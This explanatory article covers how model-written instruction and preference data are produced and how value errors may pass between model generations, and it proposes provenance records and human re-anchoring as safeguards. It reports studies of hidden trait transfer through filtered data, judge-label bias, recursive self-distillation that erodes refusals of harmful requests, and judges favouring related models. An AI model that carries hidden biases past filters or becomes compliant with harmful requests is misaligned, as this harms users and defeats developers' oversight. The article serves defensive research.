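# Tracking the Origin of AI-Generated Training Data and Returning Periodically to Human Judgment

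## Preference and instruction data, and how models came to write them

Developers turn a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, into a chat assistant by training it further on two kinds of data. Instruction data consist of prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Preference data record which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. People supplied nearly all of this material for the first assistants, but other models now supply much of it. This has made training cheaper and faster. It also means that models learn partly from the answers and judgments of earlier models, so a mistaken judgment in one can spread to later ones. Developers can respond by recording where their training data came from and periodically returning to human judgment.

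### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model first trains on a very large body of text, learning to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every step. Xiao and Zhu (2026) call this self-supervised pre-training in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about state governors, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from a Llama 3.1 base model, gave the name and the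 dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

Part of that difference comes from imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same next-token training on instruction data alone, and the model becomes more likely to produce text that resembles the example answers. This teaches it to respond to a question with an answer. However, the training data provides only one target answer per prompt and doesn't show what a worse answer looks like.

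Preference data fill that gap, and they have a practical advantage as well, since people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A single record is small. The following one is invented:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Answer A | Eating meat is wrong, because it causes suffering that most of us could avoid. |
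| Answer B | Many people hold that eating meat is wrong, because it causes suffering that most of us could avoid; others disagree. |
| Label | A preferred |

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT on comparisons that each contained a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. These parts do not show why the labeller preferred an answer, or whether the labeller was a person or a model. Whoever labelled the record above may have agreed with answer A, liked its confidence, or preferred the shorter text.

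A developer cannot ask people to compare every answer that a model produces during training, so the usual next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the fine-tuned assistant itself, with the final layer replaced. The link between scores and labels is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

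probability that the labeller prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

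The reward model only approximates what people prefer, and it is least dependable on answers unlike those it has seen. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from its starting point. The strength of that penalty, β, also determines how much a slight preference in the labels can matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the known result that the best possible assistant under this trade-off multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales. Suppose that labellers choose A over B 52% of the time, which gives a fitted reward gap of only 0.08, and that β is 0.1. The odds of A against B then rise by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2, so an assistant that began by writing the two answers equally often ends by writing A 69% of the time.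 Real training achieves neither the perfect fit nor the complete optimisation that this calculation assumes, but a slight, consistent preference in the labels can still become a much larger one in the assistant's answers.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same result to develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rearranged, the result gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained assistant is to write it than the starting model was, plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels when they are compared. By putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, a developer can train the assistant directly on the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the assistant currently ranks wrongly. In tests on models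 of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training, though Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to perform better despite their greater cost. The choice of method matters less for errors in the data than it may appear, because with DPO the assistant still learns whatever the labeller preferred.

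### How models took over the writing

Before learning from comparisons was applied to text, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and could also call a pair equally good or decline to compare it. Their feedback covered less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour of it was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip. The team kept collecting human comparisons throughout training, and found that this prevented the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function.

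InstructGPT extended the approach to general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts but no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Later attempts to measure drift away from "human judgment" also require someone to decide whose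 judgment counts.

Models took over writing instruction data in the same year. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it write new ones, then inputs and answers for them. Automatic filters removed instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones and examples with obvious formal faults, such as an answer that repeated its input. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, or roughly 470 examples for each human-written task. Training GPT-3 on this output raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT.

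The data were much less impressive than the score. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks, but only 58% of the answers to be correct and acceptable. Wang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a flawed example in the right format can still teach a model to follow instructions. A large benchmark gain is therefore poor evidence that the training data are sound, and filters for length and repetition could not detect a bad moral judgment. Training on model-written data still spread. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 on about a million examples. The examples were mostly synthetic and came from a mix of models that included other companies' systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

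Models next began to write the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Their method has two phases, the first for instruction data and the second for preference data. In the first, an assistant answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. For instance, when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommends an app, then revises its answer to warn against the idea. The revised answers become instruction data.

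In the second phase, the assistant writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model provides AI feedback by choosing between them. The judge receives the conversation, both answers as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles drawn at random, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label is the pair of probabilities that the judge assigns to the two options, so it reflects the strength of the preference. A reward model then learns from these labels as it would from human ones. Bai and colleagues point out that RLHF had already moved partway toward AI feedback, since its reward signal comes from a model and not directly from people.

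Their training set combined 182,831 comparisons labelled by the judge with 135,296 labelled by people. The human share (h, the fraction of labels or examples, by weight, that comes from people) was therefore about 43% by count. But all the human labels concerned helpfulness, so the human share for harmlessness was zero.

People can still write the principles when a model writes every label, and in this case the researchers wrote all 16. When training went on too long, the assistant became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or ended its replies with stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. The team rewrote some of the principles to discourage such answers and saw better behaviour without collecting new labels. However, the principles could not determine in advance how the model judging the responses would interpret them. The paper describes the reward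 model as distilling a language model's interpretations of the principles, so an error of interpretation can enter even when the principles themselves are sensible.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google directly compared AI labels with human labels for the same task, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They used Google's PaLM 2 models. Human evaluators preferred the assistant trained on AI labels to one that had only been fine-tuned 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%, and the differences between the two kinds of labels were not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless with AI labels and 76% with human labels. Lee and colleagues also had a judge model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well and required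 no preference dataset. In one experiment, the judge and the assistant started as the same model.

These results are good evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback in overall quality, at least on three fairly ordinary tasks. They offer little reassurance about narrower errors, because an evaluator who ranks summaries or marks a reply as harmless would be unlikely to notice that an AI judge slightly favours one way of phrasing a moral question.

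### Four safeguards

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisier than synthetic preference data but less biased. Noise tends to average out over thousands of labels, but bias does not. If the next judge model learns from biased labels, it starts with the previous judge's bias. Bias about what is good, fair or acceptable is a value error, meaning that a model's evaluative judgments systematically depart from the standard its developers meant it to follow. Four safeguards address different parts of this process.

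- A developer can record the provenance of each training example (who or what wrote, edited and labelled it, and when), which guards against finding a faulty model and being unable to tell which later data came from it.
- A limit on the share of data that models produce keeps the human share from falling so low that nothing in the training set pulls against an inherited error; it also addresses model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when models train repeatedly on model output.
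- Collecting new human preferences for each model generation, a form of re-anchoring, counters drift that builds up from one round of training to the next while the original human labels grow old.
- Comparing AI feedback with an anchor sample, a set of human judgments that the developer keeps out of training, catches a judge model whose labels depart systematically from people's.

The safeguards depend on one another. Provenance records do not show whether a label is wrong, and an anchor sample can expose an error without correcting it. A developer also cannot enforce a limit on human or model labels without knowing which are which.

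### An invented example

The safeguards are easier to compare on a single case with simple numbers. The case below and its figures are invented.

A developer trains each model generation on 100,000 comparisons. In some of these, as in the record about eating meat, the two answers differ only in whether they state a contested ethical view as settled. People labeling these pairs choose the "settled" answer 50% of the time. Each new judge model chooses it 2 percentage points more often than the labels it learned from. The first judge learns from people's labels and chooses "settled" 52% of the time, the second learns from the first judge's labels and chooses it 54% of the time, and the rate keeps rising this way until someone intervenes.

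The example uses a constant step to keep the arithmetic simple. A real judge might drift unevenly, in the other direction, or not at all. The 50% rate is the standard that the developer wants the judges to follow, and the value error in any generation is the distance between that generation's rate and 50%. The example leaves open whether an even split is the right response to a contested ethical question.

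## How errors of value pass from one model generation to the next

In the invented example, each judge model takes on the tilt of the labels it learned from and adds a little of its own. Whether real models do anything similar depends on five claims:

1. A model has a value error.
2. The error shows in the answers or labels that the model produces.
3. A second model, trained on those answers or labels, learns the error.
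4. No later step in the second model's training removes it.
5. The second model then writes or labels data for its own successor.

Researchers usually call the model that produces the data the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The error does not have to grow for the argument to hold, because it would persist indefinitely if each teacher passed on all of it. If it halved with every generation, it would soon stop mattering. The error would not be passed on if any one of the claims were false, so each claim needs its own evidence.

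### Whether a model has values to get wrong

The argument that errors of value pass from one model to the next does not require models to have values, only a tendency to produce some texts more often than others. That tendency may change with the wording of a question, but a model whose answers favour one side across many differently worded questions has a tendency that a student model could copy. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on that topic. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to each model, sampled five answers to each question, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

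A harder objection to answer is that contested moral questions have no agreed answer for a model to depart from. The developer in the invented example avoids this problem by setting its own standard. A developer that has never stated a standard can still measure drift, but has no grounds for calling it a mistake.

### Learning a view from answers that express it

An error passes most simply when the teacher's answers openly express a view and the student imitates them. Bhatia and colleagues trained base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two instruction datasets and asked the models the same questions repeatedly during training. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations between people and chatbots. The other, Alpaca, is synthetic, and its makers used the Self-Instruct method introduced by Wang and colleagues.

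The two datasets gave the same model different views on immigration. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat made it 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Training it on Alpaca made it only one point more likely to answer neutrally and 15 points more likely to support immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think the WildChat models became more neutral because the chatbot in those conversations was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, the new models inherited a stance from an earlier model although nobody had set out to teach it. Many developers would welcome neutrality on immigration, but models could inherit less welcome tendencies in the same way.

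In this case the student learned the views in its examples as well as their format, so these results also weigh against the objection that a student might learn only the format.

However, a developer can search for any view that appears openly in the data and filter it out. If a teacher model gives one-sided answers about eating meat, the developer can delete its answers on that subject and keep the ones about spreadsheets. This is the most serious objection to the claim that an error will show in the data.

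### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) severely tested that kind of filtering. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every completion that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student model, which began as a copy of the same underlying model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about the animal. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

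The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5-7B only for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose how a teacher model's preference for cats could pass to a student through numbers. A language model processes text as long lists of internal values, called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, which changes its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues tested this by cancelling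 the shift inside the teacher while leaving the instruction in place, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

This account also suggests why the effect is much weaker between different models, which represent the same concept in different ways. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much the effect weakens between small Pythia models that differ in known respects. Each student was compared with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher.

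| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in probability of the teacher's animal, among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues show that hidden traits can pass from a teacher to a student that started from different weights, although Cloud and colleagues' earlier results had suggested that the starting weights must be the same. The effect still tends to be larger when they are the same, so a developer that builds successive assistants on one base model has more reason to worry about hidden traits than one that pretrains each generation from scratch.

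Filters do not reliably stop hidden traits from passing through ordinary prose either. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher favours something like the United Kingdom or Catholicism while it answers everyday instructions. A judge model that knows the target removes any answer with even a subtle sign of the preference, yet students still acquire it, including some built on a different model. Follow-up work attributes the transfer between models to faint traces of meaning that people and judge models can often identify in the data. A better filter might therefore catch some of what this one missed, but only if the developer already knew which preference to look for.

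### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is largely a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning technique that saves computation by leaving the original model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The rank of this addition determines how many independent directions of change it allows. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer of a preference for an animal was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles, owls and wolves), weaker at lower and higher ranks, and absent when they trained all of the model's weights. If this were true in general, developers could largely avoid passing on hidden traits by using full fine-tuning.

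That explanation appears to be incomplete. Feng and colleagues noticed that Nief and colleagues had compared every rank at a single learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different lists, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

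LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier to produce but is not necessary for it. Feng and colleagues reported each student's result at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, and excluded students whose writing had become incoherent. Their percentages therefore show how large the effect can be, but are a poor guide to its size in a typical training run. Their main result is still a problem for developers, because LoRA, large datasets and penalties that keep a model close to its starting point are all routine choices, and each strengthened the transfer.

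Nief and colleagues also showed that the trait often depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, a student with a wolf preference named the wolf 50.4% of the time when asked with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, not far above the 8.9% baseline. Feng and colleagues tested their Qwen students under the system prompt used in training, so their results do not contradict this finding or establish how far the trait extends to other prompts.

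The effect also varies between models and tasks. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original result but reports that one model, Ministral, did not show it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks, but when the students trained on summaries, a preference for whales passed almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training can also raise the probability that a student shows traits related to its teacher's, which a test for the original trait would miss.

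These findings all concern hidden transfer. When Bhatia and colleagues updated every weight in their models, the students still absorbed views that the training answers expressed openly. It is also uncertain how far results about a fondness for owls apply to moral error. Feng and colleagues suspect that complex traits pass under different conditions from simple ones, and a habit of treating contested ethical views as settled is probably more complex than a preference for one animal.

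### Passing an error through labels

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge model can pass an unrelated trait to a student model, even though a judge only chooses between answers or scores them. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a judge instructed to love cats, lions or pandas picked a preferred list and a rejected one. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's animal, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed moved it away. In some cases a second round of judging and training strengthened the effect, which is the closest result in this literature to an inherited preference that grows.

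However, the researchers in this experiment did not use the judge's ordinary verdict. They ranked each list by how much the animal instruction raised the probability the judge gave it. This subtraction removes everything that a biased and an unbiased judge have in common. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that this common part makes up at least 96% of the judges' effect in their own design. Removing it therefore makes a slight bias far more prominent than it would be in practice.

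Kim and Choi left the common part in. Their two students, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, wrote invented words or numbers and received the judge's full score as a reward. They ran 48 versions of the experiment, varying the student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because of problems with the text. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found a shift towards the judge's animal after correcting for the number of tests. The shifts were small, and in several of the 17 the student's actual choice of animal barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. But when they replaced the love of animals with a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, these dispositions could carry over into the student's answers.

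Even here, the score was the probability that the judge assigned to the text, not an assessment of its quality. A judge that compares two answers using a written principle might transmit less of an unrelated trait. This hardly matters for the error in the invented example, because that error is explicit in the labels the model learns from.

### Whether later training removes the error

The claim that no later step removes the error is the easiest of the five to doubt, because preference training usually follows imitation and could correct what the student model has learned.

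Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference training had less effect than one might expect. They applied three methods, including DPO, to models already trained on instruction data, using a common preference dataset called UltraFeedback. The probability of a neutral answer fell by between 5 and 24 percentage points across abortion, immigration and climate change. They describe such changes as minimal. That seems to understate the largest change, although even that was well below the 38 points by which instruction data had moved a model on immigration.

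Bhatia and colleagues explain that in ordinary preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers often express almost the same values. One may be clearer or more complete, but if both support a policy, choosing between them cannot teach the model to oppose it. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training changed the models' stances in ways that depended on the training method.

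Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, provide further evidence that preference data can change a model's values. They searched four existing datasets for pairs in which only one answer expressed a chosen value, such as honesty or fairness. If that answer had been rejected, they swapped the labels to make it the preferred one. Models trained on the resulting pairs expressed the chosen value more often. They also began to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones, and training on any of the values tested made them more validating and sycophantic. A developer that used this method to remove an inherited error would need to check what else had changed.

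Instruction data thus seem to matter more in a typical training process, because they set the model's values early and ordinary preference data leave most of those values in place. Preference data matter more when the paired answers differ in the value at issue. The pairs in the invented example differ in this way, so they can spread the error or correct it. Adding human labels will not necessarily remove an inherited error, because people cannot choose against it if both answers in every pair they compare share it.

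### Whether the student goes on to judge its successor

A developer does not have to use its latest model to label data for the next one. It could use another company's model or pay people. A model that gives slanted answers also does not necessarily make slanted judgments. Tang and colleagues found that the abilities to transmit and acquire a preference develop separately during pretraining, with some versions of a model transmitting preferences effectively but acquiring them poorly.

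Still, the arrangement is a natural one, since a developer's own recent model is often the most convenient judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) identifies a further problem with it. In experiments across several models and benchmarks, judges favoured students trained on data from a model related to the judge. Two models counted as related if they were the same model, if one descended from the other, or if both belonged to the same family. The paper also reports that this bias is harder to detect than those already known in judge models.

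Developers may not notice an inherited error during testing. If a student model has learned its teacher's mistake and a model related to the teacher grades the student's answers, the mistake may look like good performance. Choosing a judge from a different company reduces the risk, but a company's name does not reveal a model's lineage. Tülu 3, for example, was trained on data from mixed sources.

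### Inheriting a bias and losing variety

Much of the research on training models with model-written data concerns model collapse, which is a different problem from inherited bias. Suppose a dataset contains 100 ways of answering a moral question, half of which treat the matter as settled. If the next model can produce only ten of them, five on each side, it has lost most of its variety without gaining a bias. If it can still produce all 100 but uses the "settled" ones 60% of the time, it has become biased even though its answers are almost as varied as before.

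*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of earlier work, separating studies in which feedback loops amplify an existing bias from those in which repeated training erases rare examples. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) notes that researchers have used "model collapse" in several senses. It also cites evidence that a developer can avoid collapse by adding new data to the old instead of replacing the old data. This may not help with a value error, because the old data may also contain the error.

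The two problems can occur together. A moral view that few people hold will appear in few training examples, so a model that loses rare examples may lose that view altogether. Measures of variety might detect the loss without showing that the lost examples came from one side of a moral disagreement.

### Errors that arise during repeated training

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, show that a value error can develop even in a model that initially behaves well. Their method, self-distillation, uses the same model as teacher and student. In the version with the largest effects, the model answers a prompt that includes an extra cue, then trains to give the same answer without the cue. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next step.

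The researchers used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The cues were harmless phrases such as "Excellent" and "I like Owls". The researchers then measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives results for the cue "Excellent".

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
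|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful prompts, teacher updated at every step | 97% | 94% |
| Specially selected harmless prompts, teacher updated at every step | 83% | 70% |
| 20 harmful prompts, original model kept as teacher | No increase | No increase |

The models' scores in mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so a developer that tested only general ability would have missed the change. Praise from a simulated user had a similar but milder effect. Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64%, even though this user accepted refusals and never pressed for compliance. A cue that told the model not to help did not make it more compliant.

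Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its influence, and that repeated training enlarges the change. The last row of the table supports the part about repetition, since the same prompts and cue had no such effect when the teacher stayed fixed. Training the models on their 20 original safe answers did not raise compliance either.

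Harmless prompts chosen at random did not produce the effect. To find ones that did, the researchers used an already misaligned model to identify the training examples most likely to misalign another model in the same way, a step no ordinary developer would take. However, a few harmful prompts among many harmless ones can be enough. With five harmful prompts and 15 random harmless ones, Qwen3's compliance still reached 72% and Phi-4's reached 90%. In a version of the training where the student wrote the answers, the same mixture reduced Qwen3's compliance to 14%.

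The researchers also chose which stage of training to report. They discarded stages at which more than 5% of a model's answers were nonsensical, then selected the one with the highest combined misalignment score on a separate set of questions. The reported result is therefore close to the worst point in training, and a developer that stopped earlier or later might see less misalignment. The runs were short, with six passes through the 20 prompts for Qwen3 and four for Phi-4.

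This study gives a reason to doubt that a sound first model would be enough to protect its successors, and some evidence that a fixed reference point can prevent drift. It does not demonstrate inheritance between model generations, because each round is a small update to one model, and no new model learns from an old one's data.

### The experiment that is missing

No study found so far follows a philosophical or moral error through several model generations. Bhatia and colleagues examined contested political and moral topics, but only within the training of a single generation. Magistrali and colleagues ran two rounds with a judge whose bias concerned animals. Studies of model collapse often cover many generations, but they usually track quality or variety rather than moral judgment.

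A direct test could be simple. Researchers could train a judge on labels that favour "settled" answers 52% of the time, have it label new pairs, train the next judge on those labels, and repeat for five or six generations. They could run one series on a single base model and another with a different base model each generation, and compare both with a series that began from an even split. Measuring a bias of two percentage points reliably would require thousands of comparisons per generation, but models could supply most of the labels cheaply.

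Until someone runs such a test, the case that models inherit value errors rests on separate findings about different models and traits. There is good evidence that student models absorb openly expressed views, and reasonable evidence that ordinary preference training leaves much of what they absorb in place. It is far less clear that a small moral bias would survive several generations, and the steady growth in the invented example remains an assumption.

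## Recording where each training example came from

A developer that finds a moral bias in its latest judge model will want to know which data the judge learned the bias from and which later data the judge has labelled. It can find out from provenance records, but only if it kept them while making the data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, defines provenance broadly enough to cover everyone and everything involved in producing something, including a whole dataset. But a set of 100,000 comparisons may combine prompts from contractors, answers from several models, and labels from both people and judges, so the developer needs a record for each example to find the faulty ones.

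### A record for a single comparison

A provenance record for the earlier comparison about eating meat might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Field | Entry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompt | Contractor 31 | 2 March |
| Author of answer A | Assistant 2 | 5 March |
| Author of answer B | Assistant 2 (a copy of answer A) | 5 March |
| Later edits | Contractor 58 added "Many people hold that" and "others disagree" to answer B | 9 March |
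| Labeller | Judge 2, which preferred answer A | 12 March |
| Model versions | Assistant 2 and Judge 2, each a fixed snapshot | 1 and 20 February |
| Principle applied | "Choose the clearer and more helpful answer", version 3, by two employees | 15 January |

Suppose the developer later finds that Judge 2 favours answers that present a contested ethical view as settled. The bias could come from the judge or from the principle it was given. To find out which, the developer can have Judge 2 label the same pairs using a different principle. If the bias stays the same, it probably comes from the judge, and the developer can search for every comparison Judge 2 labelled, ask people to redo those labels, and keep the rest. If the principle is at fault, the developer can search for the comparisons labelled using version 3 of the principle.

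The dates show that Judge 2 labelled the pair three days after the contractor edited answer B, so the label applies to the text now in the dataset. If the edit had come later, the label would apply to a text that no longer existed.

Recording a model's version needs particular care when the model runs on another company's servers. In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited their own start-up's system for producing synthetic Japanese speech about care handoffs. The system's records linked each of the 113 items under review to its audio, transcript and checklist of facts, but identified the models that generated the content only by floating aliases, which can refer to different versions over time. The records also did not show which speech software and code had produced each clip, and one checking prompt had no version number. Chang and Zhu concluded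 that they could not yet trace the items exactly to their sources. Their company may sell access to such data, which gives them a reason to emphasise good records, but they report gaps in their own records.

A record of the finished example also leaves out the rejected candidates. Developers commonly generate more examples than they need and keep those that pass automatic checks or a judge model's review. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for generating synthetic data, recommends keeping track of validation scores and dropped examples for this reason. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 answers, half of which treat an ethical view as settled, and a judge keeps 270 of those and 230 of the others. In the resulting dataset, 54% of the answers treat the view as settled. Without the discarded answers, the developer cannot tell whether the assistant or the judge caused the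 imbalance.

### Why a "human or synthetic" flag is not enough

A single label of "human" or "synthetic" is too simple to describe the record above. A person wrote the prompt, a model wrote both answers, another person edited one of them, and a second model chose between them using a principle that people had written. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) includes a "real or synthetic" field in its list of things to record, along with separate entries for the prompt, the annotator and the date of annotation.

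Ordinary preference data pose the same problem. In the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT, people ranked answers that models had written. A single "human" or "synthetic" flag cannot record both sources. The human share of such a dataset is 100% for labels and zero for answers, so developers need to calculate it separately for prompts, answers and labels.

Separate fields also let a developer record where an example came from without settling who its author is. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance research, raises the question of whether the author of model-written text is the person who wrote the prompt, the maker of the model, or the training data that influenced it. The developer can name the person in the prompt field and the model version in the answer field, and keep the model's training history in a separate record.

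### A rule for edited and reused data

Developers edit, paraphrase and recombine training data, so they need a rule for what happens to the record when they do. A workable rule has two parts:

- Text keeps every author it has ever had.
- A label belongs to whoever compared the answers, and applies only to the wording that they saw.

A developer calculating the human share counts text as human only if no model is among its authors, and a label as human only if a person made it. The rule gives these results in four difficult cases.

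| Case | Authors of the text | Status of the label |
|---|---|---|
| A person edits a model's draft | Model and person | Earlier labels lapse; the edited text needs a new comparison |
| A person chooses between two model answers | Model | Human |
| A model applies principles that people wrote | Unchanged | Model; the principles have their own authors |
| A model paraphrases a human text | Person and model | Earlier labels lapse; the paraphrase needs a new comparison |

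The amount a person changes in a model's draft is a poor guide to whether a value error remains. Contractor 58 changed a settled view into a contested one by adding only six words to answer B. Someone else could polish every sentence of an answer and leave the model's view intact. The rule therefore never counts an edited draft as human text, and even a contractor who rewrites nine-tenths of a model's answer adds nothing to the human share. A developer that finds this too strict can apply a different rule later if it keeps the draft beside the edited version.

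Under the rule, when a person chooses between two model answers, the model remains the only author and the person's choice stays attached as a label. People are most likely to mistake the choice for authorship when the developer reuses the preferred answer as instruction data. The distinction matters because a person can prefer an answer without endorsing it. If both answers stated a contested view as settled, for example, the person could not reject that feature by choosing between them.

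The most debatable case is a model that labels answers by applying principles written by people. The researchers who wrote the principles in *Constitutional AI* influenced every label, arguably more than any single contractor could have. But the model interpreted the principles and compared the answers, so the rule treats the labels as the model's and credits the researchers in the record's field for principles.

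A paraphrase may preserve a person's ideas but can change how firmly the text states them. A model might turn "I tend to think that eating meat is wrong" into "Eating meat is wrong". Someone who preferred the tentative version to an alternative has not expressed a preference about the firm one, so their label should not be applied to the paraphrase.

If a person and a model each wrote the same short answer, a developer that deletes the duplicate should attach both histories to the remaining copy. Chang and Zhu recommend keeping all of an item's links to its sources instead of forcing it to have one source, and stating what each link means, such as "generated from", "selected into" or "reviewed as". In their example, two files are identical, but a source produced one of them, while someone attached the source's name to the other afterwards. Nobody can tell from the files alone which is which,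 so a vague link to the source would be misleading.

### Recording the ancestry of models and datasets

Traits can pass from one model to another through training data as innocuous as lists of numbers, so a developer cannot judge the risk by reading the data. The developer has to know which model generated the data and what that model was trained on. Each model version therefore needs its own record, listing its base model, the datasets used in each stage of training, and any judge that supplied feedback. The record includes the base model because hidden traits tend to pass more strongly between models that share one.

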